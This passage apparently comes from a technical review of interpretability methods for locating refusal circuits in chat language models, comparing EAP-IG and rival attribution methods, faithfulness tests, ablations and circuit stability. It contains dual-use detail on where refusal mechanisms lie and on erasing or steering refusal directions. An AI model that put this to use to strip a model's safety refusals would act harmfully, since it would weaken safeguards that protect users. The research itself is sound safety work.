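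Results on the other tasks were more mixed. When the model had to name a capital's country, EAP-IG beat EAP by at least 0.2 in faithfulness, on a scale where 1 means the full behaviour. On the year task, it led by about 0.1 for small circuits. In the indirect-object task, the model reads that John gave something to someone and must supply "Mary". Circuits from real patching passed 0.8 on this task, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at 0.6 when the researchers used the logit difference. EAP-IG also beat EAP in two larger models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, wherever the methods differed noticeably, but patching took too much compute to include in that comparison.

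Better estimates of patching explain only part of EAP-IG's lead over EAP. Its scores correlated with real patching scores at above 0.8 on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But EAP-IG's average error was not consistently smaller, and EAP's ranking of all the edges was closer to the patching ranking. EAP-IG agreed better with patching only among roughly the top 50 edges. Accuracy on those edges matters more, because most of a model's edges hardly affect any one task.

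The later and broader test is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues built to compare such methods on the same models and data. It measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plots the results as a curve. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between this curve and perfect faithfulness of 1, so lower is better. Random circuits get a CMD of about 0.7. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. Mueller and colleagues report that EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average on both scores.

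EAP-IG does only slightly better than plain EAP on CMD. Across the eleven reported combinations of model and task, EAP-IG averages 0.068 and EAP 0.075. Nearly all of the difference comes from the indirect-object task on Qwen 2.5, where EAP-IG scored 0.02 and EAP 0.15. On the other ten combinations, the two are nearly equal, with EAP averaging 0.068 and EAP-IG 0.073. On Llama 3.1 8B, EAP did better on two of the three sets of multiple-choice questions and tied on the third. EAP-IG therefore seems more useful for avoiding EAP's occasional bad failures than for improving on it consistently. The extra passes take little enough compute to make it worth using for that reason, and it is necessary with a KL measure.

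Real patching did not always have the best score either. It did on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but it scored 0.49 on the same task in Qwen 2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because they had to run it on fewer examples. They also point out that patching is limited in the same way as EAP and EAP-IG, because all three score each edge as if it were the only one to change. A circuit test changes thousands of edges at once. If two routes can each produce a refusal alone, patching either one has little effect, so both score low even though removing both would stop the refusal. Llama-2's six heads could cause refusal but were not needed for it, which shows that refusal has such backup routes.

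The benchmark also includes a small model trained to contain a known circuit, so that its makers could check the scores against that circuit. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, EAP-IG got 0.71 with blended inputs and 0.81 with interpolated activations. Plain EAP got 0.73.

None of the benchmark's tasks involves refusal. Each has one correct answer that a single logit difference can capture, whereas a refusal can begin in many ways and spans many tokens. The results show that EAP-IG is a reasonable default, but they cannot show that it ranks the parts of a refusal circuit correctly.

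### Later rivals

Relevance patching (RelP), a 2025 method, keeps the difference in activations but replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves total attribution as it passes back from layer to layer. It needs only one backward pass. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran RelP and EAP-IG on six tasks and five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. The two methods' scores for the same example had a rank correlation of only 0.36. Their circuits for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23 at the level of heads and MLP blocks, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The circuit can therefore depend more on the attribution method than on the behaviour being studied.

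RelP may pick out somewhat more task-specific parts than EAP-IG does. When Li and Subramani removed a task's own RelP circuit, accuracy fell by 5.4 percentage points more than when they removed other tasks' circuits. For EAP-IG, the difference was 0.7 points. Neither figure is large, and none of the six tasks was refusal.

*Beyond Patching* drops the corrupted run from the scoring. Its method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, uses 100 examples of a task, with five paraphrases of each. For every example, it computes the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights and averages this over the paraphrases, which should cancel the effects of wording. Within each layer, it then applies singular value decomposition to the gradients for the attention heads or the MLP matrices to find their main directions, and keeps those that hold 95% of the gradients' total squared size. A head or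 matrix scores highly if it accounts for a large share of these directions and the examples' gradients in its layer point the same way.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, this ranking of heads was about as good as those from EAP and EAP-IG, and on four of them it did better among the top ten heads. On the indirect-object task, the top ten heads from both this method and EAP-IG all belonged to a known circuit of 26 heads. The method needs no matched pairs, which are hard to write for refusal. But it ranks whole heads and MLP matrices, not edges, and its tests covered only two models, each with at most about 160 million parameters.

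Dropping the contrast may be a disadvantage for refusal. Paraphrases of a harmful request have more in common than the refusal they provoke, since the model also has to parse each one and recognise its subject. Eswar and colleagues subtract scores on harmless prompts to remove parts that matter for any prompt, but Spectral Circuit Analysis doesn't do this when it ranks parts for one task. Its results include nine attention heads that helped with all twelve tasks tested. A researcher could filter these out by comparing rankings across tasks, as *Beyond Patching* does in a separate analysis, but would then again have to choose what to compare refusal with.

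For a study of refusal in a chat model, EAP-IG still has the strongest record among methods that score edges with little compute. Its results overlap little with RelP's, which is a good reason to run both and put more trust in the parts that both select.

### Signed and absolute scores

If M measures refusal and the researcher patches from the complying run into the refusing one, edges that support refusal get negative EAP-IG scores and edges that oppose it get positive ones. Many studies ignore the sign when they choose a circuit. Hanna and colleagues rank edges by absolute score because the components that oppose a behaviour also help shape it. In the indirect-object task, for example, several heads lower the model's performance, so a circuit without them would outperform the full model.

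C-Δθ discards the sign earlier. It scores output channels, the individual numbers that MLP blocks add to the residual stream. Kasliwal and colleagues take the absolute value of a channel's score on each prompt and then average over the prompts. They rank the channels of all layers together and keep the top 15% or 20% as the mask, the list of channels whose weights an update may change. An invented example with four prompts shows what this hides:

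| Channel | Scores on four prompts | Average | Average of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports refusal | −2, −2, −2, −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Opposes refusal | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Inconsistent | −2, 2, −2, 2 | 0 | 2 |

The last column ranks all three channels equally. The ordinary average would separate the channel that supports refusal from the one that opposes it, and taking the absolute value of that average afterwards would still exclude the inconsistent channel. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents random variation between prompts from cancelling, so a channel that reacts strongly to the wording of each opening, but in no consistent direction, can enter the mask alongside one that reliably produces refusals.

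The KL measure in C-Δθ makes the signs of the scores harder to interpret but does not remove them. Real patching can only raise the KL divergence from the clean run, since the divergence starts at zero and cannot be negative. EAP-IG takes its gradients at blended inputs, where the divergence is already above zero and a change can raise or lower it. A channel that supports the refusal prediction should therefore tend to get a positive score and one that opposes it a negative score, the reverse of the signs for a refusal measure. Taking the absolute value discards these signs.

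The loss matters less for editing than for explanation. C-Δθ uses the scores only to select which weights may change, and training then sets the direction of each change. Weakening a channel that opposes refusal is as useful as strengthening one that supports it, so a mask should include both. Eswar and colleagues could not do this because they set the selected weights to zero, so they have to know beforehand that those weights favour compliance. The loss matters more when the C-Δθ mask is used to explain how a model refuses, because some of its channels may oppose refusal, or neither support nor oppose it consistently.

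Benchmark scores depend on the sign too. According to Mueller and colleagues, CPR suits a search for parts that promote a behaviour, and CMD suits an account of everything that affects it. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD can penalise a method for correctly giving large negative scores to parts that oppose the behaviour. If the method ranks by absolute score, it includes these opposing parts early. They lower the circuit's performance, which moves it away from the full model's and worsens its CMD. A researcher who wants the parts that promote refusal should therefore select by signed score and compare methods by CPR.

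EAP-IG already computes the sign, so keeping it takes no extra computation. If a study reported the signed average next to the absolute one for each channel, readers could see how much of a mask supports refusal, how much opposes it, and how much switches between the two from prompt to prompt.

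## Testing whether the circuit is faithful

EAP-IG scores each edge separately, so the top-scoring edges may not produce a refusal on their own. To test this, a researcher has to choose a set of edges, run the model on those edges alone, and check whether it still refuses.

### From scores to a circuit

The simplest choice is to keep the n edges with the highest scores, but these edges may not connect. Suppose a model has only five edges:

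| Edge | Score |
|---|---|
| input → A | 5 |
| B → logits | 4 |
| input → C | 3 |
| C → logits | 2 |
| A → B | 1 |

The top three edges contain no complete path from the input to the logits. Researchers prune edges that are not on such a path, which here leaves an empty circuit.

Hanna and colleagues avoid this with a greedy search that works backwards from the logits. At each step, it adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node it has already reached. In the example, it adds B → logits, then C → logits, then input → C. Pruning removes B → logits because no selected edge leads into B, leaving one working path, input → C → logits.

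Hanna and colleagues found more faithful circuits with this search than by taking the top n edges. Cheng and colleagues take the top edges, but after pruning they keep adding the next-best edge until the pruned circuit reaches the intended size. They found that the greedy search produced nearly the same circuits, so refilling probably removes most of the disadvantage of taking the top edges.

Neither method determines how large the circuit should be, because the scores don't add up to the total effect. A larger circuit usually preserves more of the behaviour but is harder to understand. Researchers therefore test a range of sizes and keep the smallest circuit that passes a performance threshold. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues tried circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, and up to 2,000 when none of those passed. They aimed to keep at least 85% of the model's performance with 1% to 2% of its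 edges. The 85% threshold is a convention, and *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the usual target as 80% or more.

### The faithfulness score

A faithfulness test runs the model on the clean prompt while setting the edges outside the circuit to their corrupted values. Edges inside the circuit may also carry different values than in the clean run, because the nodes that send them may receive some corrupted inputs. The test therefore includes knock-on effects that the scores for individual edges miss.

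Faithfulness compares the result with two reference runs:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the measure of refusal, C is the circuit, M is the full model, and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every edge carries its corrupted value. Suppose m is a logit difference, equal to 6.0 for the full model, −2.0 for the empty circuit and 4.8 for the circuit. The full model is 8.0 above the empty circuit and the circuit is 6.8 above it, so faithfulness is 6.8 / 8.0 = 0.85.

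The formula subtracts the empty circuit's value because the model might score 4.8 even with every edge corrupted. The circuit would then have contributed nothing, but dividing 4.8 by 6.0 would still give 0.8. The formula becomes unreliable when the two reference runs have similar values, because a small change in the circuit's value then changes the score a lot.

Faithfulness does not measure how often a circuit refuses. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.85 may have a logit difference of 4.8, which makes the refusal token about 120 times as likely as the compliant one. But if the full model has a logit difference of 1.0 and the empty circuit has −7.0, a circuit with the same faithfulness has −0.2, so it slightly favours compliance on a prompt that the full model refuses. A study of refusal should therefore report both faithfulness and how often the circuit's answer differs from the full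 model's.

Faithfulness can also be above 1, if the circuit leaves out parts that oppose refusal, or below 0, if the circuit favours refusal even less than the empty circuit does. Averaging can hide such scores. For example, a circuit that scores 1.2 on half the prompts and 0.5 on the other half averages 0.85.

### Completeness, minimality and controls

A faithful circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but the rest of the model may be enough too. A circuit is complete if it includes all the important routes. To test completeness, the researcher runs the model on the circuit's complement, which contains every edge outside the circuit. If the complement scores −1.8 in the first example, its faithfulness is 0.2 / 8.0 = 0.025, so the model produces little refusal without the circuit. If it scores 5.0, its faithfulness is 0.875, and the circuit has missed a backup route that works as well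 as the circuit.

The same pair of edge sets can also be tested from the complying run. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, set out four combinations, which for refusal become:

| Run that the researcher starts from | Edges that take values from the other run | Expected result for a good circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | those outside the circuit | the model still refuses |
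| Refusing | those in the circuit | the model complies |
| Complying | those in the circuit | the model refuses |
| Complying | those outside the circuit | the model still complies |

The six attention heads found in Llama-2 show why one test is not enough. They partly passed the test in the third row because they could cause refusal, but failed the one in the second row because they were not needed for it.

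Studies do not always run the same test, so their numbers may not be comparable. *Beyond Patching* corrupts the highest-ranked parts and measures how quickly the model's performance changes, which tests whether those parts are needed. Eswar and colleagues also test by removal, setting their selected rows to zero and measuring refusal. Neither test measures how much of the behaviour the selected parts could produce alone.

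A circuit is minimal if it contains no unnecessary edges. Checking this fully would mean removing edges one at a time and in groups, which takes too much compute for a circuit with thousands of edges. In practice, researchers add edges in order of score and report the smallest circuit that passes the threshold. A better ordering might give a smaller circuit.

A random circuit of the same size is a further control. If it also scores 0.85, removing almost any edges has little effect, and attribution has not localised refusal. The random circuit should contain complete paths, as the chosen circuit does. Otherwise it may score poorly only because its edges do not connect.

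### Circuits for steered refusal

Cheng and colleagues applied these tests to refusal in three chat models. Their corrupted run is the unsteered model, so the empty circuit is simply that model. As in their scoring, they use teacher forcing with the steered model's response and average over the positions where the steered and unsteered models would choose different tokens. These are the smallest circuits that reached 0.85:

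| Model | Steering starts at layer | Edges from that layer on | Edges in the circuit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 15 | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 20 | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

The complement had a faithfulness near 0 at every circuit size tested. Random circuits twice as large as the chosen ones scored below 0.10 in Gemma and Llama. In Gemma, 1,800 random edges preserved less than a tenth of the effect, while 900 selected edges preserved 85% of it. The edges selected by attribution score clearly matter for steering.

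The circuits also did not depend much on how the steering vector was made. For Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues trained two kinds of vector besides the standard difference between averages. They trained one to make responses with the desired behaviour more likely, and the other to favour them over responses without it. The vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42. In Llama, the circuits for the three kinds needed 13,500, 12,000 and 16,500 edges to reach 0.85.

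Cheng and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared edges divided by the size of the smaller circuit. When they compared smaller circuits with larger ones from another vector, the overlap was consistently about 90% or more. Two random circuits that each contain 10% of the edges would overlap by about 10%. This measure gives higher values than Jaccard overlap when the circuits differ in size. For example, if a circuit of 300 edges lies entirely inside one of 1,200, its overlap is 100% but its Jaccard overlap is 25%.

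Circuits can share most of their edges and still behave differently, so Cheng and colleagues also tested whether one vector's circuit works for another. They took the smallest faithful circuit for one vector, steered the model with a different vector, and allowed the steering to act only through that circuit. Faithfulness remained high for every combination in Gemma and Llama. They did not run this test on Qwen. The result suggests that different vectors, added at the same layer, produce refusal through much the same circuit.

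They appear to have scored the edges and tested the circuits on the same prompts, which would make the circuits look somewhat more faithful than they would be on new prompts. The exchange test partly checks for this, because each borrowed circuit had to work on responses the model wrote under a different vector, but the prompts still came from the same two sets.

Feeding the model its earlier response also makes the test easier, because at the tenth word of a refusal, the circuit already has nine words to continue from. A high average therefore does not show that the circuit would write the whole refusal by itself. Letting the model generate freely with only the circuit intact would test that directly.

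The main limitation is that these circuits carry the effect of an added vector, which may differ from ordinary refusal. The steering vector enters at one point, so its whole effect must pass through the edges leaving that point. Gemma has only 188 such edges, and about 71 are in the 900-edge circuit. Cutting the strongest of them could stop most of the effect even if the later layers contained many backup routes. The complement's score near 0 is therefore weaker evidence that the circuit is complete for ordinary refusal, where information about the request can reach the later layers in many ways.

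A direct test would be to run the steering circuit on a harmful prompt without the vector, leaving the earlier layers intact and giving the later edges outside the circuit their values from a matched harmless prompt. High faithfulness would be good evidence that ordinary refusal uses the same circuit. Low faithfulness would suggest that the vector causes refusals through a different mechanism, or that the matched prompts differ in something the circuit does not carry.

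### The choice of replacement values

A faithfulness score depends on how the researcher removes the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues call any such removal an ablation and describe six choices it involves:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons
- whether to replace the outputs of whole nodes, single edges or complete paths
- what to put in their place
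- whether to do this at all tokens or only some
- whether to start from the clean run or the corrupted one
- whether to replace the circuit or its complement

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

In tests of previously published circuits, faithfulness scores changed greatly with choices that seemed minor. The main example is the circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Its discoverers defined the circuit by its edges but tested it by replacing whole nodes, which is a looser test. If A, B and C are all in the circuit but the edge from A to C is not, replacing the nodes outside the circuit leaves that edge working, so information can take a route that the circuit supposedly excludes.

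The replacement values determine what the circuit has to do. In the bomb-and-pie experiment, values from the pie run still encode that the user wants instructions for making something. A circuit can rely on that and supply only the difference between a bomb and a pie. If the researcher uses zeros instead, the circuit also has to process the grammar and recognise that the text is a request, so a circuit that passes with pie values could fail with zeros. Average values over many unrelated harmless requests fall in between, since they preserve what all requests have in common but not the content of this one.

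Replacing activations with zeros can also push a model so far outside its normal range that it breaks, even when the removed parts are unimportant. Hanna and colleagues therefore use values from a matched corrupted prompt. They expected average values to give similar results, but the findings of Miller and colleagues make that unsafe to assume. Researchers studying refusal can test their circuit with both corrupted-prompt and average values. A circuit that passes only one of these tests supports a narrower claim.

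Miller and colleagues argue that each ablation tests the circuit on a different task. They do not recommend a single correct ablation, but say that researchers should state exactly what the circuit is supposed to explain. "These edges produce refusal" is too vague, whereas a particular ablation can test whether the edges carry the difference between a harmful request and a harmless one with the same wording.

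### How much a circuit changes with the data

A circuit also depends on which prompts are in the dataset. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat an edge's score as an estimate of its average effect over all the prompts that could have been used. They studied three simple language tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, one of them trained to follow instructions. For each task they created 100 datasets by resampling the original examples with replacement (bootstrapping), and repeated the whole circuit search on each. In other experiments they paraphrased the prompts, corrupted them differently, or changed how they combined the scores.

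Small changes of this kind produced very different circuits, and the gradient approximation was only part of the cause. Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of patching each edge on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, and found that the effect varied widely from one prompt to the next. EAP and its variants added further errors. No combination of settings consistently gave more stable circuits.

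Choosing edges by a cut-off makes the instability worse. Suppose one edge has a true average effect of 1.00 and another has 0.98, and each effect varies independently between prompts with a standard deviation of 2. A dataset of 100 prompts would rank the stronger edge higher only about 53% of the time, so if the cut-off falls between the two, chance largely determines which one enters the circuit. It would take about 80,000 prompts for the difference to be twice its standard error.

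Swapping two such edges may hardly affect faithfulness, because their effects are about the same size. Unstable membership is therefore a small problem if the circuit only needs to work, but a more serious one if the goal is to explain refusal through the role of each edge, since another sample of prompts might have produced a different explanation that fits equally well.

The overlap that Cheng and colleagues found looks much more stable, but they changed the steering vector and kept the same underlying prompts, layer and scoring method, whereas Méloux and colleagues changed the data and the method. Cheng and colleagues also averaged over tens of thousands of positions in Gemma, which should reduce random variation. Their result shows that the route is similar for different vectors, but it does not measure how much the circuit would change with new prompts.

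Méloux and colleagues recommend bootstrapping routinely and reporting how much the resulting circuits differ. For refusal, a researcher could resample the prompt pairs 100 times and record how often each edge enters the circuit. An edge that appears in 98 of the 100 circuits deserves more attention than one that appears in 40, even if both are in the circuit from the original data. The researcher should resample whole prompts rather than individual tokens, because tokens within a response are closely related.

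### Consistency and specificity

A circuit may be stable but not specific to refusal. Li and Subramani distinguish consistency, which is whether the same parts recur across examples of a task, from specificity, which is whether those parts matter more for that task than for others. They studied six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, but not refusal.

For each task, they used 1,000 examples to find the circuit and another 200 to test it. They scored every part of the model on each example and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. A part entered the task's circuit if it was in at least half of these circuits. They did this for attention heads and whole MLP blocks (234 to 1,188 per model), and again for the hundreds of thousands of individual neurons in the MLP blocks.

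With EAP-IG, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of an example's own circuit when the parts were heads and blocks, but only 3.9% when they were neurons. The 88.6% figure is partly due to the lenient rule for including parts in the task circuit. When a part had to appear in every example's circuit to be included, the average coverage for heads and blocks fell to 38.5%.

To measure specificity, Li and Subramani removed circuits by setting their outputs to zero. With EAP-IG, the accuracy lost on a task differed by only 0.7 percentage points between removing its own circuit and removing other tasks' circuits when the circuits were made of heads and blocks, but by 29.4 points when they were made of neurons. Circuits of neurons were therefore specific and circuits of heads and blocks were not, which is the reverse of the result for consistency. Replacing the outputs with averages instead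 of zeros led to the same conclusions.

The heads and blocks were important even though they were not specific to one task. On most tasks, removing them did more damage than removing a random set with the same numbers of heads and blocks. The model seems to need them for nearly everything. Even the parts that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's were usually no more specific. The exception was addition, where removing the parts that only its circuit contained took away 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

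A refusal circuit could easily have the same weakness. Writing "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" requires grammar and the ability to continue a sentence, so the circuit may include parts that the model uses for any reply. Neither the faithfulness score nor the complement test penalises including them. Removing a part that the model needs to write sensible text also stops it from refusing.

Researchers can test specificity by removing the refusal circuit and measuring performance on unrelated tasks, then removing circuits for those tasks and measuring refusal. They should read the answers as well as count refusals, since a broken model that writes nonsense has also stopped refusing. The random control should contain the same mix of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit, as it does in Li and Subramani's experiments. An MLP block usually does much more than a single head, so a random set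 of mostly heads would be too weak a comparison.

### One circuit or several

A model may use several mechanisms to refuse the prompts in a dataset, and Rai and colleagues showed that measuring faithfulness can fail to reveal this. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found one circuit for addition and another for recalling which object is in which box, each containing 5% of the edges. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on the box task. The box circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition.

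They then mixed equal numbers of examples from both tasks and searched for a single circuit of the same size. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, at least as good as the separate circuits. Of its edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only the combined circuit and its scores could have taken it for one mechanism.

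Different versions of a single task can cause the same problem. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, the difficulty or the subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 new prompts from related variants. A circuit failed to transfer if it did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than the expected random variation. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants:

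| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. In Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. The 86 pairs that transferred in only one direction are harder to interpret, because one variant's mechanism may contain the other's or the two may only partly overlap. The 7 pairs that failed in both directions are the clearest evidence of different mechanisms, but they are only 5% of the total.

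Edge overlap would not have identified these failures reliably. Pairs that failed in both directions had a median Jaccard overlap of 0.45, compared with 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. The failing pairs overlapped less, as expected, but the difference was small.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples by their individual edge scores, then searching for a circuit in each group. This separated different tasks cleanly. Within a task, it separated the variants in all 7 pairs that had failed in both directions, but the resulting circuits clearly differed in what they explained for only 4 of those pairs. For the other pairs, it was not consistently better than splitting the examples at random. The groups are therefore hypotheses that need their own faithfulness tests.

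Refusal likely involves several mechanisms. Joad and colleagues found that models still declined many unanswerable requests after their safety direction was removed, and even harmful requests range from weapons to hate speech to legal advice. A researcher can find a separate circuit for each category and test it on the others. If the weapons circuit is faithful on hate speech and the hate speech circuit is faithful on weapons, one circuit may describe both fairly well. If not, a circuit found on the combined data might pass its test by joining two mechanisms, and a developer who strengthened it would change both.

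### Testing a mask of weights

The C-Δθ mask is harder to test because it lists MLP output channels and contains no attention heads or edges. Kasliwal and colleagues evaluate the method in 30 settings, covering six models and five harm categories. They measure refusal of harmful prompts, over-refusal and how well the model keeps its general abilities. They take all three measurements after the weight update. The updated model can score well even if the mask is unfaithful, because training can create a new route to refusal through whichever weights it is allowed to change.

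A faithfulness test would run the unedited model with every channel outside the mask set to its value from the compliant run. With the KL measure that C-Δθ uses, the full model scores 0, so the formula simplifies to 1 − m(C) / m(∅). If the KL divergence is 2.0 with all channels corrupted, m(∅), and 0.3 with only the channels in the mask intact, m(C), faithfulness is 1 − 0.3 / 2.0 = 0.85.

The researcher would also have to choose between running the attention heads normally and fixing their values to those from the compliant run. Heads that run normally can attend directly to the refusal template and may continue the refusal with little help from the MLP blocks. The KL divergence would then be low even with every channel corrupted, so it would be little evidence that the mask is faithful. If the heads' values are fixed, the masked channels have to produce the refusal without them, which the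 method isn't meant to show they can do. Reporting both versions would show how much of the refusal passes through the MLP channels, and how much of that passes through the masked ones.

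## Where the circuits lie and how far studies agree

Researchers have located refusal in early, middle and late layers, and in both attention heads and MLP blocks. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in which components each method could select. For example, a method that scores only MLP blocks cannot identify attention heads, and one that starts at layer 15 cannot identify anything in layer 6.

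In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) erased the refusal direction from the outputs of individual attention layers and MLP blocks instead of using EAP-IG. They looked for a small set of these components that would reproduce most of the effect of erasing the direction from the residual stream. The table compares their work with four other studies.

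| Study | Models | What the method could select | Where the selected parts lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasliwal and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | MLP output channels in layers 1–31 | layers 1–6 and layer 31 |
| Siu and colleagues | four models, 2 to 24 billion parameters | whole attention layers and MLP blocks before layer 13, 14, 17 or 19 | layers 4–18, more MLP blocks than attention layers |
| Cheng and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 3 8B | edges from layer 12, 15 or 20 onwards | edges into attention values, MLP blocks and the logits |
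| Eswar and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and two smaller models | rows of all attention and MLP matrices | mostly rows inside the MLP blocks, at depths that vary with the scoring method |
| *Beyond Shallow Alignment* | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 3 8B | MLP blocks and heads in the five layers with the largest effect | late layers |

### Early, middle or late layers

The C-Δθ mask for Llama 3.1 8B contains 25,395 of 126,976 output channels, or 20%. Kasliwal and colleagues exclude the first block, so the total covers 31 layers of 4,096 channels each. The mask is dense in layers 1 to 6 and in layer 31, the last, and sparse in between. They suggest that the early layers form the representations refusal needs and that the last layer commits the model to its answer. They associate the middle layers with reasoning, and think that leaving these layers largely untouched helps explain why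 the edited models keep most of their general abilities.

The mask's shape may have a simpler explanation. The mask was made from two runs that contain the same request and differ only in the opening of the answer. Early layers respond largely to the words themselves, so their activations will differ wherever the openings use different words. The last MLP block writes almost directly to the logits, so it affects every prediction. Two openings unrelated to refusal might therefore produce a mask with the same shape.

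Siu and colleagues found no refusal circuit components in the first four layers of any of their models. They started with the embeddings and every attention layer and MLP block before the layer where erasing the refusal direction worked best. They then repeatedly removed the least useful component until any further removal would have reduced the effect by more than five percentage points.

| Model | Parts at the start | Attention layers kept | MLP blocks kept | Share kept | Effect retained |
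|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 27 | 5 | 8 | 48.1% | 88.3% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 39 | 4 | 7 | 28.2% | 90.9% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 29 | 2 | 9 | 37.9% | 96.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35 | 2 | 8 | 28.6% | 100.5% |

The parts outside the set had almost no effect by themselves in Gemma (1.6%) and Phi (3.3%). They scored 17.8% in Mistral and 34.6% in Qwen, so those two models also carry some of the refusal signal elsewhere. The search does not guarantee the smallest possible set, and Siu and colleagues claim only that the sets are sufficient. When they broke ties at random, between 8 and 12 parts remained in every version. The sets contain few parts but are still large, because a single MLP block contains thousands of neurons.

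The absence of early layers conflicts with the C-Δθ mask less directly than it seems to, because erasing the direction from a block's output removes only what that block writes along the direction. An early block might detect the word "bomb" and pass this on in some other form, which a later block turns into the refusal direction. The early block would matter for refusal, but Siu and colleagues' search would discard it.

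Two of the studies examined Gemma 2 2B, and their results fit together because they cover separate layers. Siu and colleagues could select parts only from layers 0 to 12, and they found that layers 4 to 12 assemble the refusal direction. Cheng and colleagues added a steering vector at layer 15 and traced its effect to the output. Together, the results suggest that attention layers and MLP blocks in the first half of the model build the direction and later ones turn it into an answer. But one study erased a direction and the other added one, at different layers, so nobody has yet traced a single refusal through both stages.

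### Attention heads or MLP blocks

Cheng and colleagues took the strongest edges in each steering circuit (100 in Gemma, 1,000 in Llama and 1,500 in Qwen) and counted how many lead to each kind of input. Nearly all lead to attention values, MLP blocks or the final output rather than to queries or keys, so steering seems to change what heads copy much more than where they attend.

They tested this by freezing attention. At each new token, they ran the model without steering and stored each head's attention pattern. They then ran it with steering but forced the heads to use the stored patterns. Averaged over three models and two sets of prompts, the success rate of steering fell by only 8.83 percentage points (range 3 to 15). Freezing the values instead lowered it by 64 points, and removing the steering vector's direct effect on the MLP blocks lowered it by 45.

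The way Cheng and colleagues steer may explain much of this result. They add the same vector at every token, which shifts all the values in the same direction. A head's output is a weighted average of those values, so it shifts in that direction whichever tokens the head attends to. They call this shift the steering value vector, and removing it alone caused a 47-point drop. In an ordinary refusal, the harmful words occupy particular positions in the prompt, and some head has to attend to them to bring that information to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. Queries and keys could therefore matter a great deal in ordinary refusals even though steering hardly depends on them.

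Eswar and colleagues report that refusal is concentrated in the MLP blocks. One of their scoring methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), works backwards through the model from the refusal measure. At each step, LRP divides a number's relevance among the inputs that produced it, in proportion to their contributions. If a number is the sum of 4 and 1 and has a relevance of 10, the inputs receive 8 and 2. The total relevance stays roughly constant from layer to layer, and every row of every weight matrix receives a share.

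In Llama 3.1 8B, 77.6% of the top 1% of rows chosen by LRP belong to the gate and up projections. An MLP block reads the residual stream through these two matrices, multiplies their outputs together, and writes the result back through a third matrix, the down projection. The gate and up projections contain 28,672 of the 43,008 rows in each layer, so choosing rows at random would already give them a share of about 67%.

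| Rows in Llama 3.1 8B | Share of all rows | Share of LRP's top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| MLP gate and up projections | 66.7% | 77.6% |
| Attention | 23.8% | about 15% |
| MLP down projection | 9.5% | about 7% |

A random choice of rows would also fall mostly in the gate and up projections, and LRP selects rows there only about 1.16 times as often as chance would. In Qwen 3 8B, these projections contain 69.4% of the selected rows, compared with 63.2% by chance. MLP rows are therefore somewhat over-represented among the top rows, but they dominate mostly because there are so many of them.

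C-Δθ could not select any of these gate and up rows because its output channels correspond to rows of the down projection, which make up less than a tenth of the pool in the row audit. Kasliwal and colleagues chose these channels partly because EAP-IG gave MLP outputs the highest scores in every setting they analysed. LRP selects down-projection rows slightly less often than chance, but the audit penalises rows that matter for predicting ordinary text, and those are mostly in the down projection. The audit also selects for rows that favour compliance, whereas C-Δθ ignores the sign of the score. The two methods therefore mapped different things in the same model.

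Siu and colleagues kept 45 components across four models, 32 of which were MLP blocks. But when they broke the refusal direction down by source, attention layers supplied most of the signal that separates harmful from harmless prompts. The MLP contributions were spread more widely, and some pushed against refusal.

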